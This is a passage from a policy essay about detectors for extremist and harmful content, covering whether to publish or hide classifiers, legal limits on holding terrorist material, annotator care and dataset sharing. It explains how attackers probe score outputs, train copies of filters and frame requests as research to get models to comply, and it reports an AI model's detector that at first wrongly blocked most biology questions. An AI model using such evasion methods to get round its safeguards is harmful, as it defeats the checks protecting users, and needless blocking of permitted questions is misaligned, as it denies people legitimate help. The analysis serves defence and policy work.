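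Training a detector on better examples of harmless content can therefore greatly reduce wrongful blocking. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the detector's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data from them and retrained the detector. The number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The drop was so large partly because the original rules were so broad. Professional research in areas such as virology remains blocked, and the update took about two months, during which students and doctors had to use the old version.

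### Probing and copying

Dalvi and colleagues assumed in their main experiments that the spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, considered this unrealistic and studied how much an attacker could learn from outside. They found efficient ways to learn enough to evade linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature of a message, and demonstrated these methods on spam. Modern detectors are far more complicated, but the automated attack on Anthropic's guard models also worked without access to their weights.

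What an outsider can learn depends on what the operator reveals. A decision to flag or pass an item carries at most one bit of information. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to

log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits

An attacker can also tell from the score whether a change brought an item closer to the threshold, while the decision changes only when the item crosses it. With enough scores or decisions, an attacker can train a copy of the detector and test further changes on it in private. In the spam experiment, copies trained on decisions alone worked about as well as the original filters.

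An operator can make evasion harder by hiding scores, limiting the number of queries and watching for accounts that repeatedly trigger the detector, which Sharma and colleagues recommend. These measures work better for a company that sells access to a model than for a social media platform, because anyone can open several accounts and a platform can't hide whether a post is still online.

An operator could also act without telling the user. Anthropic first did this with safeguards that limited the use of Fable 5 to develop advanced language models. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these safeguards visible. Secret enforcement gives attackers less to learn from, but it also prevents people from appealing mistakes they don't know about.

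### The case for secrecy

Publishing a detector's weights removes all of these obstacles. An opponent can test as many versions of a post as they like on their own computer, see the exact scores, and upload only a version that passes. The operator sees none of the failed attempts, which would otherwise have been a warning and a source of training data. Publication is also permanent. The operator can change the version it runs, but opponents can keep studying the old one, and the new one may share many of its weaknesses.

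Vidgen and colleagues considered this risk before publishing their models and data. They judged misuse unlikely because the weaknesses they reported were already known and the models were still limited. This reasoning is convincing for a research model that no platform uses, but much less so for a detector that protects a real site, because a post that passes the published detector in testing will probably pass on the site too.

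Keeping a detector secret, however, protects only what attackers can't learn by probing it. Secrecy may delay a casual propagandist for a long time but a skilled attacker for only a few days. The actual delays are unknown, because none of these studies compared a published detector with a secret one under the same attacks.

### The case for openness

Outsiders can find mistakes that a developer has missed or would rather not discuss. When researchers ran HateCheck on Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, Perspective correctly classified 90% of the hateful texts but only 48% of the harmless ones. They could do this because Perspective lets outsiders submit text. Outsiders could not test the Home Office's detector this way, so whether it wrongly flagged footage from Syria remained unresolved.

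Even when outsiders can query a detector, they may not be able to test it properly. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes that Anthropic can adjust Fable 5's guard models at any time, so any test of Fable 5 with them measures a system that can change. Disputes are also hard to settle. When a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had found some of the outputs came from other models and the rest contained only public information. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent use had found no dangerous bypass, which may well be right, but outsiders can't repeat that review because the conversations are private.

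The strongest argument for openness is that many platforms would otherwise have no good detector. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that develops and shares such tools. FOSDEM's *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, the description of a talk at an open-source software conference, gives ROOST's reasoning that most safety tools are closed and usually unavailable to smaller platforms, and that companies keep building the same things separately. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey, its software for detecting abuse with rules each platform can write. ROOST has also welcomed open detectors from the game company Roblox and the AI company Mistral into its community.

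If extremists look for the least prepared platforms, giving those platforms a detector could do more good than keeping a large platform's detector secret. But Tech Policy Press points out that ROOST's free tools may be hard to fit into existing systems, and that each platform still has to write its own rules about what to remove. A site run by three volunteers may struggle with both, and with reviewing what the detector flags.

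### Publishing the detector but not the rules

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight detectors that take a developer's written policy as input along with the content to be checked. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they classify whether the content breaks the policy and give their reasoning. Ordinary detectors have to infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI said it released the two models as a preview to get feedback from researchers and safety teams. It developed them with help from ROOST, which tested them and identified what developers needed.

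This design makes openness less risky because a platform can use a public detector and keep its policy private. An opponent with the weights would have to guess the policy before testing posts against it. But most platforms publish general rules against terrorism, so a rough guess may be enough, and the detector's explanations could then help the opponent see why a post was flagged. The protection is weaker still if many platforms use the same ready-made policy. OpenAI has begun publishing such policies, starting with a set for protecting teenagers, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

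The bigger benefit may be speed, because when extremists adopt a new term or symbol, a platform can add a sentence to its policy the same day instead of collecting hundreds of examples and retraining. The platform also doesn't need to store an archive of propaganda, which avoids many of the risks of a leak. But someone still has to notice the new term, and a policy worded too broadly will flag journalists and researchers who discuss it.

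OpenAI acknowledges that a detector trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than its own detectors, which are also slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives. In its products, OpenAI uses smaller, faster detectors to choose what a similar internal reasoning system should check. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning used up to 16% of all computing power. A small platform could do the same, but the reasoning system would never check anything an opponent got past the fast detector.

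When many platforms use the same open detector, a disguise that works on one may work on all of them. Platforms can reduce this risk by adding their own training examples, combining detectors that make different mistakes, and keeping their thresholds private. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and their separate detector were more independent of each other than the errors of two separate detectors, and that combining the probe and the detector stopped more attacks than either alone.

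The case for publishing detectors is weaker for weapons, because a single detailed answer could do great harm and the companies whose models could give one can afford to build their own detectors. Publishing those detectors would help attackers practice evading them and would do little for small platforms. For propaganda, publishing looks like the better default, because one missed post usually matters less and many sites have no detector.

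## Storing, sharing and publishing harmful data

A team can publish a detector without releasing its training data. Withholding the data does little good if someone steals it, but before the team plans for theft, it has to make sure it is allowed to hold the data.

### Permission to hold the material

Section 58 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since April 2019 it has also been an offence to view such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison.

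A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act lists academic research and journalism as examples. The list is open-ended, so a company that trains a detector or tests its own model may also have a reasonable excuse. But its staff could be certain only after prosecutors had charged somebody and a court had accepted the excuse.

Most propaganda falls outside section 58. In *R v K* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that the offence covers documents of practical use to a terrorist, but not documents that only encourage terrorism. It therefore covers a bomb-making manual but not a speech praising a bomber. A team that copies a whole channel may well collect both kinds of document.

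The University of Edinburgh's guidance page *Counter terrorism and security* warns staff and students that sharing terrorist publications to encourage terrorism is a crime under the Terrorism Act 2006. The offence also covers people who are reckless about whether sharing them will encourage terrorism, so a team has a legal reason to check who is asking for its data.

EU law mainly covers what platforms show the public. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) explains that platforms must remove terrorist content within an hour of an alert from the authorities. The 2021 regulation that sets this deadline exempts material published for research, education, journalism or art, or to counter terrorism, though the authorities must assess whether that is the true purpose. Under the regulation's recitals, material behind a registration page counts as public only if users get in automatically. A dataset released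 only after someone reads each request should therefore fall outside the regulation, while an open download has to rely on the exemption.

### Permission to test

The UK has gone further for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested whether a model could make such images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, let the Secretary of State create a defence for authorised testers, but it will not apply until ministers make regulations and authorise someone to test.

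The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation and make breaking those conditions a crime punishable by a fine. An expert group will work to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support the testers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

There is no equivalent defence for terrorism offences. The existing defence applies only to a list of offences involving sexual, obscene or indecent material. The Secretary of State can change the list, and the wording of that power doesn't limit it to images. But in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, the Home Office explained the power as a way to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images. Using it for terrorism would go well beyond that purpose.

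The gap is less serious than it would be for abuse images, because section 58 already includes an open-ended excuse defence. But company testers have no way to get permission in advance, so some cautious companies may test less and know less about what their models will write. Permission doesn't stop an archive from leaking, but a government can require secure storage as a condition of granting it.

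Programs that generate harmful content could face a separate ban. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), by the UK's then independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined whether existing law could deal with terrorist uses of generative AI. Hall suggested banning the creation or possession of programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred, according to John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*. Under such a ban, a team that fine-tunes a model to write racist posts for a detector might be liable unless a court found that the model was designed for another purpose.

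Parliament could avoid this problem by copying the 2026 Act's offence for programs that create child abuse images, which has a defence for people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime. It is unclear whether Parliament will adopt the proposal. Hall's term ended in November 2026, and Rupert Jones succeeded him, according to the website of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation.

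### Storage, access logs and personal data

The University of Edinburgh strongly advises its researchers to get ethics approval before accessing extremist material and to keep the material in the university's secure storage. Isolated storage, a separate system that only named people can open, makes theft harder. It also reduces the chance of accidents, such as a propaganda file ending up in the training data for a company's main model.

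A log of who opened or copied each file can help a team trace a leak to an insider. If the log also records changes, the team can find out who altered a label. The log does not help against poisoned posts that were already on a forum when the team copied it, or against outsiders who probe the finished detector.

The main drawback of isolating the data is slower work, because the computers that train the models must have access to it. Steigerwald and colleagues trained 469 models over about 4,000 hours of GPU time for their German competition entry. A team doing the same with private messages would have to isolate part of its computing cluster as well as its archive.

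Removing personal data limits the harm if the stored data leaks. COUNTER's annotators replaced names by hand, which takes time but had little effect on detector performance. De Kock and colleagues kept user IDs in IYKYK, their collection of 19.4 million posts from Stormfront and Incels. Their ethics board considered the project low-risk because the posts were public and the users anonymous. This gives too little weight to the risk of linking one person's posts over 20 years, though it is a fair view of any single post. Replacing each ID with a random code would have taken little work and would at least have made it harder to look up an account on the forum.

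### Care for annotators

Reading extremist material can harm annotators even if the data never leaks. Riabi and colleagues report that the violence in COUNTER's posts affected their annotators' psychological well-being, and they call some of the material borderline traumatizing. They gave the team access to a mental health service and measured the material's effects through debriefing interviews and surveys about as thorough as the forms used to assess post-traumatic stress disorder. Their institution was still evaluating the results at publication, so the paper doesn't show how well the support worked.

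De Kock and colleagues worked only with annotators who had a risk management plan for their mental health and personal safety. The plan needs to cover safety because forum members may target people who study them. Chandna, Aboujenane and Naseem (2025) describe *ExtremeAIGC*, a set of AI-generated images of extremist events. In their ethics statement, they report paying annotators fairly and holding several review sessions, but don't mention psychological support.

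A team that outsources labelling may not know how many posts each annotator read in a day or whether anyone offered them help. For example, a contractor produced COUNTER's first labels, and Riabi and colleagues had little information about how it did so. A team could require a daily limit and support for annotators in the contract, though it would probably pay more.

Protecting annotators can also conflict with getting good labels. For IYKYK, a single expert for each forum had up to 30,500 example posts to read. A second expert would have made the labels more reliable, but would also have had to read all the posts. One compromise is to give the second reader only a random sample and the cases the first found difficult. A language model could sort the obvious cases, but people would still need to check some of its work.

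### Retention limits

Setting a deletion date limits how much data can be stolen and for how long. It also helps people who have left a movement, because posts they deleted from a forum may survive in a research copy.

The benefit grows with the number of copies. Suppose each organisation that holds a dataset has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. With 20 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

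1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If all 20 keep their copies for five years, it rises to

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a team that shares data widely should also ask recipients to delete it.

None of the ethics statements for COUNTER, IYKYK, ExtremeAIGC or the German competition entry gives a deletion date. There are good reasons to keep data, since detectors retrained without old examples can stop recognising old tricks, and a team accused of mislabelling a post has to be able to look at it again. Some companies that shared hashes through GIFCT, the industry's counterterrorism forum, could not recheck them because they had deleted the original files.

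The EU regulation requires platforms to keep terrorist content for six months after removing it, mainly so that people can appeal and police can investigate. Authorities can extend this period when they need to. A research team could follow this model by deleting account details and raw copies soon after labelling and keeping the altered text for longer, though it could then no longer study how individual users changed.

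### Sharing terms

The four projects chose quite different terms.

| Dataset | Contents | Who can get it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COUNTER | 7,799 real posts, with personal details replaced in most of them | Researchers who ask | For research |
| IYKYK | 19.4 million real posts with user IDs, word lists and trained models | Verified researchers who ask | A memorandum requiring responsible use |
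| ExtremeAIGC | AI-generated images of extremist events | People doing "ethical research" | Academic licence, no commercial use |
| German synthetic tweets | 2,634 tweets, the prompt and its settings | Anyone | Creative Commons licence, no commercial use |

Riabi and colleagues call their COUNTER dataset publicly available in their abstract, but write in their ethics statement that they release it only to researchers on request, to reduce the risk that somebody uses it to profile or prosecute people. Chandna and colleagues also restrict access, but don't describe in their ethics statement how they decide whether a project is ethical. De Kock and colleagues set the most specific conditions, requiring applicants to be researchers and to accept written obligations.

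Vetting keeps out casual misusers and gives the team a list of everyone who has a copy. But it takes staff time for as long as the dataset exists, and the person who handles requests may leave or lose funding.

A ban on commercial use does little to prevent harm. A propagandist has no reason to respect it, and probably isn't trying to make money anyway. But it may stop a social media company from using the data to train a detector that protects its users. The ban may still make sense if a team wants companies to pay for its work.

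### What a paper prints

A paper can reveal material from a dataset that stays private. De Kock and colleagues left usernames out of their paper and avoided overly distressing examples, but they printed three forum posts, and a reader who searches for the exact wording may find the accounts that posted them. Paraphrasing the posts would prevent this. In a paper about coded language, where the exact words matter, researchers could put a real term into a made-up sentence.

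Researchers face a similar question when they report a detector's failures. Error rates for each type of content help developers find weaknesses, but a list of missed posts also gives people trying to evade the detector examples to copy. A team can publish the rates and share the list with other defenders on request. Readers then have to trust that the missed posts were harmful, which is a significant drawback when annotators disagree as much as COUNTER's did.

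### Two releases compared

A team can choose the terms of a release by asking what is new in it, who would benefit from it, whether anyone could withdraw it later, and whether a smaller release would be enough. The answers for IYKYK and the German tweets are quite different.

The posts in IYKYK were already public, but IYKYK adds the linked history of each account, expert-checked word lists and models trained on the posts. Researchers who build detectors gain most from these additions. De Kock and colleagues list generating toxic text, unjust profiling and pre-emptive prosecution as possible misuses. Generating toxic text is the least worrying of these, since propagandists have better tools for it.

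Profiling is a more serious risk, and vetting may not stop it, because a criminologist who works with a police force might well count as a verified researcher. The memorandum then has to prevent profiling, which it can do only if it clearly prohibits tracking individuals.

After sharing IYKYK, the team can ask a recipient to delete a copy but can't confirm that every backup is gone. Many projects would need only a smaller release. To adapt the detector XLM-T, the researchers used only the text of about 9 million posts from each forum. A project that just needs a better detector could use the adapted model without receiving any posts. The team could also remove the part of the model that predicts missing words, which a classifier doesn't need.

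The researchers' method for finding coded words relies partly on social patterns in conversations, so it probably also needs data showing which posts share an author. Random codes would work just as well as real user IDs for this. It would probably be best to share the model with most applicants, the text with fewer, and post histories linked by author only with projects that can show they need them.

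The German tweets are a much easier case, because a propagandist could get similar text elsewhere. The prompt may be more useful to a propagandist than the tweets, because it got the model to write calls for violence. But Tech Against Terrorism's tests found that simply presenting a request as research made models much more likely to comply, so other people can find wording that works. OpenAI can also train later models to refuse this prompt.

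The benefit of the tweets is uncertain too. One of the team's six submissions included some detectors trained without them. It scored 1.5 points higher than the previous submission on attacks on the democratic order and 3.2 points lower on violence. But it also used twelve detectors instead of nine, so the changes in score may not be due to the tweets.

Steigerwald and colleagues can't withdraw the release, because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable for anyone who follows the terms. They could have published the tweets and sent the prompt only to researchers who asked, but this would have made little difference to security, so open release seems reasonable here. Other teams should check what their prompts contain before publishing them. GPT-5.4 was given five real tweets per class to generate the published ones, and those real tweets come under the competition's own licence.

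### What AI companies disclose

Much less is public about how AI companies handle such data. Heath compared three system cards, the documents that companies publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a kind of disallowed content that OpenAI tested for, and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions extremism as a red-teaming scenario. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has nothing similar. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in these cards, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests covered legal propaganda, calls for violence or both.

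Heath's account covers whether the companies test for extremism, but not how much test material they hold, who can open it, when they delete it or how they look after the people who read it. Academic teams, with far less money, have told the public more about their annotators.

The wider industry has also left these questions open. GIFCT's working group on AI, made up of independent experts, reported in December 2025 that measures such as red-teaming and fine-tuning on terrorist material require "complex and sensitive datasets". The group listed the need for such data as a limitation, along with cost and the very uneven quality of red-teaming, but gave no advice on how to store the datasets, how long to keep them or how to protect annotators.

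The report also describes plans for an online hub where GIFCT members could share information about threats, starting with a tagged dataset. It includes a promise to maintain user privacy, but doesn't explain who inside a member company could open the dataset or when the company would have to delete its copy. GIFCT should set these rules before the hub opens, because it will be much harder to change them once dozens of companies have copies.

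### Whether AI rules should name terrorism

Heath argues that companies and governments have paid too little attention to terrorism as an AI risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework for severe risks from their most advanced models, but none treats terrorism as a separate risk area. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists only as people who might use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists such weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as risks. The US standards institute's AI risk framework doesn't mention terrorism, and a guide from the UN's counterterrorism office is voluntary.

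Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article, similarly complains that officials and AI companies concentrate on the worst attacks and may miss more likely ones.

The description is useful, but it doesn't follow that terrorism needs its own category. The frameworks are for catastrophic harm, but most of the evidence suggests that AI makes ordinary terrorists somewhat more efficient. Heath acknowledges that some scholars consider the threat overstated. Existing categories also cover part of the threat, since a chatbot that recruits for Islamic State could count as harmful manipulation. Heath works as a red-teamer for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a company that turns red-teaming results into governance advice, so he could benefit from the extra testing he recommends.

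The argument is stronger for disclosure. A company whose framework doesn't name terrorism has less reason to explain how it tests for that risk or what material it keeps. Companies could disclose both in a short section of each system card without classifying all propaganda as a catastrophic risk.

Some of Heath's recommendations would create more data to protect. He wants AI companies, platforms and governments to share jailbreak patterns and signs of misuse, perhaps through GIFCT. Defenders would learn about attacks sooner, but the shared collection would be valuable to attackers, and each new member would add another way for it to leak. Members should exchange working prompts only when descriptions of an attack aren't enough.

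### The case against restriction

Researchers can't properly check a result without the data. For example, Riabi and colleagues had the posts for COUNTER graded again after a contractor had labelled them. If they had accepted the contractor's labels, they would have published a more confident but less accurate account of the problem.

Access on request may also favour people who already know the dataset's owners. De Kock and colleagues, who reported a new best result on one of COUNTER's English tasks, included Arij Riabi, COUNTER's first author. This is not improper, but their access to the data doesn't show that a stranger could have got it as easily.

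Restricting access is a particular problem for safety tests, because new models appear every few months. Heath cites two academic tests of how models respond to terrorism-related requests, one with 2,250 requests and the other with 3,840, and notes that neither is repeated. If a team keeps its test questions private, nobody else can run them on the next model, but publishing them lets developers train their models to pass. Some teams could publish part of a test and keep the rest private to check whether models have simply learned the public questions.

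Poorer institutions have more trouble meeting the conditions. The University of Edinburgh can offer its researchers an ethics committee and secure storage. A small charity that monitors extremism in a language few platforms support may have neither, and UK law doesn't list its work as a reasonable excuse. GIFCT's experts found gaps in moderation between languages and regions, and little uptake of joint safety work among small AI companies. They set GIFCT's hub for members as a near-term goal and support for underrepresented regions as a long-term one. If the same institutions keep getting access, detectors will probably keep working best in the languages those institutions study.

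Access agreements are also hard to enforce. A university that discovers a breach can refuse further access or complain to the researcher's employer, but suing somebody in another country would be slow and expensive. Often it won't discover the breach. Giving each recipient a copy with a different canary string could help it trace a leak, unless the person who leaked the data removed the string. The UK's planned permission for testers of abuse imagery could be much stronger than an access agreement, because breaking its conditions could be a crime.

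Putting everything online would exclude nobody, but it couldn't be undone. These objections don't justify doing that, but they are a reason to find ways to share data without handing over copies. A host could run researchers' code on the data in a closed system and return only the results. A charity with no secure storage could then use the same posts as a rich university, and reviewers could repeat a published experiment.

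The host would have to pay for the computing and check that the results don't contain the posts. Few universities could afford this alone, so governments or the platforms that need better detectors would probably have to fund it.
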